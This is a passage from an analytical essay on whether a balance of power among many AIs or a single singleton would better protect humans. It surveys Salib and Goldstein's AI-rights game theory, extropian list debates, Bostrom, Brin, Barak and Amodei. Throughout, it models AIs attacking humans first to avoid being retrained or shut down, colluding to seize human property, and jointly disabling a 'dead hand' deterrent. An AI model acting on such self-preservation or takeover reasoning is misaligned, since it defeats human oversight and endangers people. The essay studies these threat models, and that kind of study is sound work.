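A balance of power, and even a working system of law among the powerful, can exist alongside the robbery of everyone else. Colonized peoples eventually won independence, partly by making foreign rule expensive and partly by appealing to voters in the countries that ruled them. Humans might be unable to use either method against a superintelligence.

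In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, another episode of Filan's podcast AXRP, Salib offers a more hopeful comparison. The United States could take Guatemala's natural resources without any serious military obstacle. He thinks it refrains because force is costly and Guatemalans are happy to sell it coffee. But in 1954 the CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government, which had taken land from an American fruit company.

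Salib and Goldstein also give an example in which robbing a minority did hurt other people. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants whom it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones, because they couldn't recover a loan if the borrower was in prison. Hanson and Assadi expect this kind of alarm to restrain AIs, but it did not restrain the inquisitors, who used the money to find more victims while the country's commerce suffered. The king and the nobility could do little to stop them.

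Statistical evidence suggests that trade promotes peace. Saumitra Jha found that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases each side could hurt the other, so these studies don't show what trade achieves on its own.

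### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose changing AIs' legal position to make peace more attractive to them. Their article in the *Virginia Law Review* is mainly about AIs of "moderate power", which might defeat humanity but would also risk defeat.

Today the company that makes an AI owns it. If the AI's goals differ from the company's, the company will want to retrain it or shut it down, and the courts and police will support the company. This gives the AI a reason to strike first, and humans who foresee this have a reason to strike before it does. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with these payoffs:

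| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans are peaceful, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. The AI therefore does better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. Both sides end up with 1,000 in this prisoner's dilemma, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Threatening the AI with further punishment would have little effect, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

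A right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem. Suppose humans make the AI work for them but promise to keep it running. The AI will rebel unless it gets more than 1,000, and humans will keep it working only if they get more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met if there is 5,000 to share, but not if there is 3,999. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right, since whatever the AI gains from it comes out of their share.

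Salib and Goldstein prefer the right to make contracts, because both sides gain from a sale. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, since there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court can enforce an exchange of computing time for a new vaccine. In the model, each side gains 3 from a sale like this. After 1,667 sales, each has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack, and they can keep trading.

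The AI would also need property rights, so that nobody could take what it earned. It would need the right to sue people who damaged it (a tort claim), because otherwise people could use threats to get what they would have had to buy.

Even with these rights, peace is only one of two stable outcomes. If either side expects the other to attack, it does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights early, while humans could still dominate the AIs, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

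### How long trade would have to last

An AI deciding whether to attack would consider only the trade still to come. In the model, once it expected fewer than 1,667 further sales, it would gain more by attacking than by trading. Humans would foresee this and attack a little earlier, the AI would try to attack before them, and so on back to the present. Salib agreed in the interview that peace can break down in this way if both sides can foresee an end to useful trade. Filan suggested that perhaps nobody should then investigate how long trade will last. Salib thought it was probably better to know, because people could use the law to keep trade worthwhile for longer.

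The AI must also be very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just require more sales. This is true only if the discount is tiny. If each sale were worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, an endless series would be worth only 3,000, so no number of sales could match an attack. For sales to match an attack, the discount would have to be below 0.06%. With one sale a day, the AI would have to value a gain a year away at about 80% or more of the same gain today.

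For the model to cover humans, they must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think this depends on which resource AIs are short of. If computer chips are scarce, humans could remain useful, because they don't need advanced chips to live and could do jobs that would otherwise require them. If energy is scarce, an AI that does the same work with less energy than humans would rather seize the power stations and let humans "starve in the dark".

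In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan 2026), Assadi says that Salib and Goldstein envisage AIs that still want to employ people, for example to maintain data centres. His own proposal does not require this, because it relies on the AIs' fear for their own property.

### When humans can no longer do harm

The prisoner's dilemma exists because fighting harms both sides. An AI that attacks gets a payoff of 5,000 if humans stay peaceful, but only 1,000 if they attack too. If humans could not harm it, it would get 5,000 in both cases. It would have no reason to regret a war, so there would be no dilemma for the law to solve. Salib and Goldstein accept this, writing that "We are dead either way" if the first AIs to be considered for rights are that powerful.

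They think an AI would have to be very powerful to reach this point, partly because a long future of trade might be worth more than a quick victory. But their model gives the winner of a war a single payoff of 5,000, whereas trade yields a payoff every round. A real AI could keep producing with the land and energy it seized. If its machines produced 3 per round there, it would earn as much as it had from trading with humans and would have the 5,000 as well. Thompson's AI, which taxes people, had the same reason to replace them once machines could use their land.

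Another weakness of the contracts is that only other AIs could enforce them. Damages awarded against an AI would help a human only if someone could make the AI pay, and by this point no human could. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player, so their model has no other AIs to do this. They argue that this may be realistic because copies of the first human-level AI might share its goals and act together. In a world of ten separate AIs, a human's contract with one of them would protect the human only as far as the other nine were willing to enforce it.

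Salib and Goldstein's alternative is to make sure that humans can still do some harm. An off switch that worked only some of the time would still deter an AI. A "dead hand", a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs tried to take over, might also deter one. It is named after a Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles even if the country's leaders were dead.

In the example with no defenders, an attacker gains 98 more by robbing humans than by trading with them. If it would lose 500 from losing the supply of chips, a dead hand with a one in five chance of working would deter it. The other nine AIs would each lose 500 too, so they would have a reason to stop the robbery even if they cared nothing about human property. An AI with a 50% chance of stopping the robbery would save 50 on average, far more than the 1 it would save by protecting its trade.

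But all ten AIs would be safer without the dead hand. They could disable it together without threatening the peace among themselves, and afterwards none of them would have this reason to defend humans.

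## How the premise divided those who want many powers from those who want one

People who want superintelligence to be safe can work on the machines' goals or on the laws and institutions around them. The number of powerful machines they expect largely determines which approach looks more useful to them.

Hoffman argues in *Paths to singleton* that if one AI controls everything, giving it values compatible with human survival might be the only problem that matters. If several AIs share control, it may be more important to set up institutions that give them all a lasting reason to cooperate with one another and with people.

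Suppose *q* is the chance that a single AI ends up in control, *v* the chance that its goals would protect people, and *w* the chance that law would protect people if several AIs remained. The overall chance that people are safe is then

*qv* + (1 − *q*)*w*

Someone who puts *q* at 90% should expect a 10-point rise in *v* to add 9 percentage points of safety, and the same rise in *w* to add only 1. For someone who puts *q* at 10%, the figures are reversed. So two people could agree on how hard it is to write good laws and to build good goals, and still recommend opposite priorities.

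Disputes about a balance of power among AIs often mix up three claims: that it will arise, that it would be good for people, and that people can deliberately maintain it. None of these implies the others, since a balance could arise by itself and be terrible to live under, or be good for people but impossible to maintain.

### "Checks and balances in the nature of things"

In *Delicate complexity?* (November 1998), written two years after his exchange with Hanson about AIs policing each other, Bostrom tried to describe how the extropians' list was divided. He thought that Hanson, Sandberg and perhaps More saw "lots of checks and balances in the nature of things", so that many different strategies would always coexist. Yudkowsky and, to some extent, Bostrom thought the future might be more brittle and could easily collapse into something simple, such as a universe converted into one giant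 pleasure machine. Bostrom guessed that this division would turn out to be one of the basic dimensions of transhumanist thinking.

Hanson (1998) replied in December that this didn't capture his opinion well. He wasn't sure how much complexity would survive in the long term, but he expected it to last because the world was already very complex and he foresaw no sudden change big enough to wipe that out. He also thought investment in older systems would encourage newer ones to stay compatible with them.

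Hanson's view is weaker than the one Bostrom described, in which the balance is inherent and would survive any speed of progress. Hanson's balance depends on there being no sudden jump, and he and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about whether there would be one.

Another subscriber, Billy Brown, made two of the claims at once. Yudkowsky had asked whether Brown trusted humans more than AIs, and said he himself would trust an AI over any person on the list. Brown answered, "I don't trust any single being with unlimited power". He argued that people were more likely to stay safe if a large community of near-equals constrained one another.

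Brown also expected that community to exist, because even a fairly specialised nanotechnology machine would have more components than a space shuttle, so progress would come in small steps and no group would get far ahead. An AI that could do this design work in an afternoon would undermine the forecast, but not Brown's reason for wanting a balance.

### Contracts or proven values

Hanson's preference for law is clearest in his reply to a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers on the prospect of machines rapidly surpassing human intelligence. Chalmers described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems, and any systems they create, would always have certain benign values.

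In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson objected that even attempting this would take strict controls and regimentation. He proposed strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, so that people could save for their later years and pay younger generations to preserve particular loyalties. For example, someone might leave money to an AI on condition that it kept looking after a town. If courts enforced such contracts consistently for everyone, the practice would become deeply entrenched. Later generations would hesitate to break old contracts, since this might weaken all the others that their own society depended on.

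Hanson had a point that proof is difficult. If each generation of AIs passed on its values with 99% reliability, the values would have only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred generations. But the same arithmetic applies to a contract that each generation has a 1% chance of breaking. Contracts are safer only if the breaker loses something by it, so Hanson's advice relies on the balance premise. He acknowledged that his advice would not work in every scenario.

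A reader of the post raised a problem that could arise even with many AIs and honest courts. Oxygen corrodes metal and feeds fires, so 100 trillion AIs might vote to remove it from the atmosphere. They could subsidise everyone alive who needed it and charge later users the market price. The reader asked on what basis 10 billion humans could object. Hyperinflation could similarly wipe out human savings. Neither change would break a contract, and enforcement protects people only against dangers that they or the lawmakers foresaw.

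### One AI or a thousand

In May 2004, on the mailing list SL4, Mark Waser argued for building several "Friendly" AIs, meaning AIs whose goals reliably protect people. He imagined one of them changing its goals in a way that passed every test, only for unexpected events to make the change disastrous. Three other Friendly AIs that had not made the change could outvote that AI and have the change reversed.

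If each of the four had an independent 10% chance of making such a mistake, three or more would be wrong about 0.4% of the time, and they would split two against two about 5% of the time. If a shared design flaw made them all go wrong together, the chance of disaster would still be 10%.

Yudkowsky answered in the thread *One or more AIs??* with a letter he had sent to Drexler a year earlier. He thought people distrust a single mind because humans can't merge. He imagined a society that sends urgent messages by runner and has learned never to rely on just one. The society then meets runners who can combine their bodies into a single runner with a spare for every part.

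Suppose a runner has ten parts, each with a 10% chance of failing, and stops if any part fails. The combined runner stops only if both copies of the same part fail.

| Runners | Chance that the message arrives |
|---|---|
| One | 35% |
| Two, running separately | 58% |
| Two, combined | 90% |
| Twelve, running separately | 99% |

Yudkowsky was right that the combined pair can never do worse than the same two runners separately. He also thought it would probably be much more reliable than a dozen separate runners, but that depends on how many parts each runner has and how often they fail. If each part has a 5% chance of failing, the dozen do better when each runner has ten parts. With a hundred parts each, the combined pair would succeed 78% of the time and the dozen only 7%.

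The comparison leaves out the danger that an AI with mistaken goals, unlike a runner whose knee gives way, may carry on and resist correction. A combined AI would need parts that could notice the mistake and overrule it. Waser had anticipated this and argued that an AI with enough internal partitions should count as several AIs anyway.

By then the two men were partly disagreeing about words. Yudkowsky (1998) had already doubted that the distinction between "many" and "one" was valid, and had asked when a module stops being a visual cortex and starts being a human. For safety, the important question is whether a mistake in one part can spread before the other parts catch it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) says that a single aligned AI has no backup if its alignment is subtly wrong, but that spreading capability across many agents creates more points of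 failure and makes oversight harder.

In the rest of his letter, Yudkowsky discusses AIs that don't care about people. He argues that a peace among AIs could leave humans out, which is also the point of the later comparison with the hen. Two equally powerful AIs, one wanting paperclips and the other staples, might divide the solar system between them, including whatever humans were using. He says people tend to extend their laws to outsiders because evolution gave them a sense of fairness, which these AIs would lack. In people it persists even where it no longer serves them, like the taste for sugar and fat.

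Yudkowsky added that if humans could somehow seriously threaten both AIs, they could make the same threat against a single AI that wanted both paperclips and staples. He therefore saw getting AIs to treat humans well as much the same problem "whether N=1000 or N=1".

I think this is wrong about the threat to side with a rival. Suppose five of the ten equal AIs want to rob humans, the other five resist, and humans have a power of 1. The attackers have 5 of the 11 units of power and a 45% chance of success. A single AI with a power of 10 would have a 91% chance against the same humans. Rivalry among AIs can help humans even if none of the AIs likes them, but only if some of the AIs have their own reasons to resist.

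The example of paperclips and staples doesn't rebut Waser's argument either, because his AIs already valued people. He wanted several AIs as a safeguard against mistakes in otherwise good goals.

Goertzel had suggested a riskier form of insurance that January. He wrote that it might be much easier to build an AI with a 1% or 20% chance of being Friendly than one with a 99.99% chance, in which case it could make sense to disperse many of the less reliable ones across space. Yudkowsky doubted that it would be much easier, and compared the idea to writing a program with a 1% chance of being a spreadsheet. Even if Goertzel was right, a hundred AIs with a 1% chance each would have a 63% chance of including at least one that was Friendly, but about 99 of them would probably be unfriendly. The plan would need distance or some other barrier to keep the unfriendly ones away from people.

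### Bostrom's case for a good singleton

Yudkowsky thought the number of AIs made little difference, but Bostrom argued that having many independent powers could itself be harmful. In his 2006 note on singletons, Bostrom wrote that all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, some of which might be impossible to solve while many independent agencies remained at the top.

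His first example was an arms race, which wastes resources even if it never leads to war. In a balance of ten equal AIs, if all of them double their power, each still has one tenth of the total, and a lone attacker has the same 10% chance as before. But an AI that refused to double would have only one nineteenth of the total. Each has to keep up, so they could use ever more land and energy for weapons without any of them becoming safer. Humans who lived on that land would be worse off even if nobody attacked them.

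Bostrom took his second example from Hanson. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who settle around a star and then launch "seeds" towards more distant stars. The colonists who stay at the frontier are the ones whose strategies give the highest sustainable average speed, whatever anyone else prefers. When Hanson announced the paper to the list, he explained that this result depends on nobody being able to enforce property rights in unsettled places.

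Suppose one group saves most of what it finds and advances at 10% of the speed of light, while another burns nearly everything and advances at 11%. After 10,000 years, the second group will be 100 light years ahead and will reach every new star first. The wasteful strategy will take over the frontier even if the thrifty colonists never adopt it.

Dai suggested that other colonists in the area could enforce property rights. Hanson replied that any effective property rights would slow colonisation. Some colonists could then slip ahead of the rest, and catching them would become roughly exponentially harder as their lead grew. Hanson, who trusted law to keep AIs peaceful, had thus described a world of many powers in which law fails because nobody can catch those who break it.

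In November 1998, Bostrom explained his idea of a singleton by contrasting it with the scenario in Hanson's paper, which he said was incompatible with a singleton because it was "globally wasteful". When another subscriber called the idea a "noncoercive world government", Bostrom answered that a singleton could make it physically impossible for uploads to harm or rob one another. Hanson (1998) then put the concept in economic terms. He took Bostrom to mean a world without market or government failures, which one could describe as optimising something rather than as a set of agents in conflict.

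The waste is not certain even without a singleton. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short journeys and go through many generations, which gives selection time to work. Longer journeys with fewer generations might lead to different strategies. Hanson (2008) wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinated during a crucial era.

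The third problem was extreme inequality. A state, an elite group or one person might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. Bostrom accepted that the winner might then form a singleton, but thought that a singleton created earlier could have shared the benefits more equally. In this example the balance breaks down, whereas his first two apply to a balance that lasts.

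Bostrom also worried that evolutionary competition might favour forms of life that nobody would value. A singleton could prevent this by changing which traits succeeded, and in *The Future of Human Evolution* he argued that taking control of our own evolution would require one. One of the essay's scenarios, "The Mindless Outsourcers", begins with uploaded people making many copies of themselves.

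He did not think every singleton would be acceptable. If one state among many goes bad, others may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or give its people a better example to follow. A singleton has no outside powers to correct it, so the whole civilisation would go bad with it. Trying to create one by force while other powers were still strong could also start a war, although trying to prevent one could do harm too.

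Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. People had moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. He thought better surveillance might continue this trend, while wider use of cryptography might work against it by making strong central control harder. Once formed, a singleton might be permanently stable.

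Hoffman assumes that worlds with many powers can turn into singletons but that singletons always last. If a balance had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 63% chance of collapsing within a century and a 99% chance within 500 years. Someone who wants the balance to protect people indefinitely must therefore explain why the risk of collapse would fall over time, for example because institutions became stronger with age. Bostrom returned to the problem in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he considered how a singleton might still form after several powers had survived the arrival of machine superintelligence.

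Expectations could also raise that risk. Hoffman notes that an agent who thinks a singleton is possible but not inevitable might make an extraordinary investment to become one, or to stop someone else from becoming one.

### Many powers as something to build

By 2026, the idea of a single superintelligent agent dominated AI research, according to *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), and most work on alignment (making AIs pursue the goals people intend) focused on making that agent safe. Thinkers in the opposing tradition argue that people should try to avoid having such an agent.

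Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, begin with James Madison's remark that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. They argue that civilisation is already a superintelligence, and they measure its intelligence by the problems it can solve for others. They use a thought experiment that Miller and Drexler published in 1988, in which a box of algae and fish can turn light into chemical energy, a box with a person inside can solve more kinds of problem, and a box containing an industrial civilisation can solve vastly more.

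Civilisation has no single goal. But people mostly agree to an exchange only if they expect to benefit, so voluntary exchanges tend, imperfectly, to leave some people better off and nobody worse off. Peterson and her co-authors want AIs to join this process, and they want different parties to release many AIs at once, serving many different ends. They quote and build on the idea of AI systems controlling one another, which came from Drexler, the recipient of Yudkowsky's 2003 letter.

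Peterson and colleagues don't predict that a balance among many AIs will arise by itself. They agree with Bostrom that a sudden takeoff is more likely than a slow one. But they argue that if people could control the first powerful AI well enough to choose its goals, people could use that control to set up such a balance instead. They compare the search for perfect goals to the old political question of who should rule, and think philosophers were right to ask instead whether there had to be a single ruler.

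I don't think being able to choose one AI's goals implies being able to create a balance among many. A balance also requires rival groups to release their AIs at the same time, and the AIs to stay "non-coercive". Coercion could be hard to define, since a majority could vote to remove the oxygen while obeying the law. The plan's main attraction is that this definition might still be easier to write than a complete account of what people value.

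Peterson and her colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. They want secure computers, because a mathematical proof that a program is secure holds however intelligent the attacker is. But such a proof assumes that the hardware works as designed. They estimate that trustworthy processors would be at least ten times slower, and security measures that add even 3% overhead rarely become widespread. Their defence against nanotechnology would be a network of watchers that watched each other. Governments could design it in advance, but the first one able to build it might attack before the others were ready. They write that they "see no simple answer to this challenge".

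They also expect human skills to become nearly worthless, so they want people to own capital. They support Drexler's proposal for an "Inheritance Day", on which everyone alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. Trustees would hold most of these resources at first, because hardly anyone has experience managing such property. The shares would give people something to live on without taking from anyone else. But the proposal depends on enforceable ownership of distant resources, which Hanson's model of the frontier lacks.

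Peterson and her colleagues, like the Foresight Institute's chapter on voluntary cooperation, take as a model the United States Constitution, whose framers aimed to avoid tyranny rather than to design an ideal government. They say that it kept most of its integrity for its first 150 years, although it allowed slavery for the first 76 of them.

The science fiction writer David Brin draws more on history. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that markets, democracy, science, courts and sports all use regulated competition to expose errors, and that societies built on them have been far more creative than those run from the top. He wants many types of AI to hold one another accountable through the same kind of competition, with humans taking part as far as they can.

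Brin doesn't expect a balance among many AIs to come about naturally. He thinks rigid hierarchies may be the usual fate of civilisations, which could explain why we see no others in the universe. His essay is partly addressed to future AIs, which he hopes will notice this absence and try something different. He is appealing to their judgement, since an AI already in control would have to choose to create its own rivals. Brin also warns that AIs could easily divide themselves into independent units but might find it hard to keep those units separate.

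Readers on LessWrong had attacked an earlier essay by Brin, in which "mega minds" would contend politely and under civil rules. In *Friendlier AI through politics*, one of them objected that AIs that didn't use force on each other would already be friendly in the important respect, so Brin was assuming the problem solved. This objection is fair if the rules work only because the AIs want to obey them, but less so if the other AIs can punish those that break them. Another participant wrote, "We want more than 2 AIs," worried that democracies tend to decay into two-party systems.

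### Barak and Amodei on concentrated power

The recent version of this dispute is mostly about which people and companies will control AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026), in *All Watched Over*, worries that concentration of power, whether in a few organisations or in the AI itself, could be the "default path". In the 1970s, hobbyists turned computing away from IBM's giant machines towards small personal ones. AI is moving the other way, because the most reliable way to make it more intelligent is to use more computing power, data and electricity. The few parties that can afford this might capture all the economic value.

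Barak was answering Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had suggested, as one uncertain possibility, that AIs with human values might one day decide how to distribute resources to people. Barak thought this looked like a benevolent dictatorship, with AIs as parents and humans as children. He wants no party to have a monopoly on intelligence, and he writes that a model's personality, however good, can never replace the democratic process. His view resembles Hanson's preference for law over values, but he traces it to the computer hobbyists and to American checks and balances, and does not mention the extropians.

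Barak refers to Amodei's 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, only in a note, where he says that he agrees with many parts of both essays. In that essay, Amodei also worries about the concentration of power. He concludes that drones, better computer security and other defences could protect a country from an AI-powered dictatorship only if comparably powerful AI backed them. That protection would depend on a balance of power in AI, which he doubts will last, because self-improvement may let the leader increase its lead.

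He adds that a balance would not be enough. The world could divide into several autocratic blocs, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, none able to defeat the others and each using AI to repress its own people. Those people, with no powerful AI of their own, would be in the same position as humans among ten AIs that defend only one another. Because of transaction costs, Amodei also doubts that comparative advantage would protect them economically.

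Amodei wants the United States and its democratic allies to lead in AI so that they can contain autocracies. To stop them from abusing this lead, he would ban AI-powered domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and put more than a handful of people in charge of any drone army. He counts AI companies, including his own, among the possible threats.

Barak's essay objects directly to this kind of plan, though without naming Amodei. He warns against the belief that "good guys must win" and take charge, because centralised means may not lead to a decentralised future. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which quotes Bostrom's definition of a singleton, raises a related doubt about whether a state that won the race could stay internally stable. In the extreme case, one person might command millions of superintelligent systems. But Barak's essay doesn't explain how open societies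 would protect themselves if an autocracy won the race, which is the problem Amodei is trying to solve.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe. Most of these writers would agree, since they give different answers to the three claims:

| | Will a balance arise? | Would it be good for people? | Can people keep it up by design? |
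|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, from 1998 | Probably, if development stays continuous | Yes where law is enforceable, but wasteful where it isn't | Mainly wants to entrench contract law |
| Brown, 1998 | Yes, because progress comes in small steps | Yes | Does not discuss it |
| Yudkowsky, 2004 | Treats the number of AIs as unimportant | Not unless the AIs value people | Would work on goals instead |
| Bostrom, 2006 | Thinks an eventual singleton more likely than not | Could bring arms races and waste | Sees advantages in a good singleton |
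| Peterson and colleagues | Probably not by itself | Yes | Yes, with secure computers and the right institutions |
| Brin, 2026 | Not naturally | Yes | Possibly, but keeping AIs separate is hard |
| Barak, 2026 | Fears that concentration is the default | Yes | Yes, if people build it in from the start |
| Amodei, 2026 | Doubts that it would last | Not by itself | Wants democracies to lead, under strict limits |

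Only Hanson and Brown expect the balance to arise without much help. The later defenders of many powers mostly no longer predict this and instead treat the balance as something people must build, as Moravec did with his antitrust clauses. This makes their position easier to defend against Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but it requires much more of people. Hanson advised them in 1996 to rely on institutions they already had, while Peterson, Brin and Barak need them to create new ones before any AI becomes too strong.

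### Who would enforce the balance

Supporters who want to build a balance are also closer to Bostrom than they may appear. The network of watchers that Peterson and her colleagues describe would have "an effective monopoly of force". Brin thinks competition quickly collapses unless someone makes the rules, and he allows for a light-handed "overmind" to supervise the AIs. Bostrom wrote that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents and act only as a subtle enforcer of basic security. If the watchers or the overmind could prevent every threat to their own supremacy, they would be a singleton by his definition.

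A weaker enforcer might avoid this. Suppose an enforcer with a power of 7 joins the ten equal AIs and also gains 2 from trading with humans. If all ten attacked human property together, they would have 10 of the 17 units of power and a 59% chance of success. Each could expect about 1.8, slightly less than it gets from trade, so the enforcer would deter even a unanimous plot. The enforcer could not safely rob humans by itself either, because it would have only a 41% chance of success if all ten AIs resisted.

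But the enforcer could look for accomplices. If three of the AIs joined it, the group would again have 10 of the 17 units, and each of the four attackers could expect about 4.4. Without the enforcer, a profitable attack needed six conspirators. The other AIs might also decline to defend humans, and then the enforcer would need no accomplices. Its designers would therefore have to give it goals that protect people, or find someone else who could restrain it. Peterson and her colleagues quote Madison on the same difficulty. Once a government can control the governed, he wrote, its designers must "oblige it to control itself".
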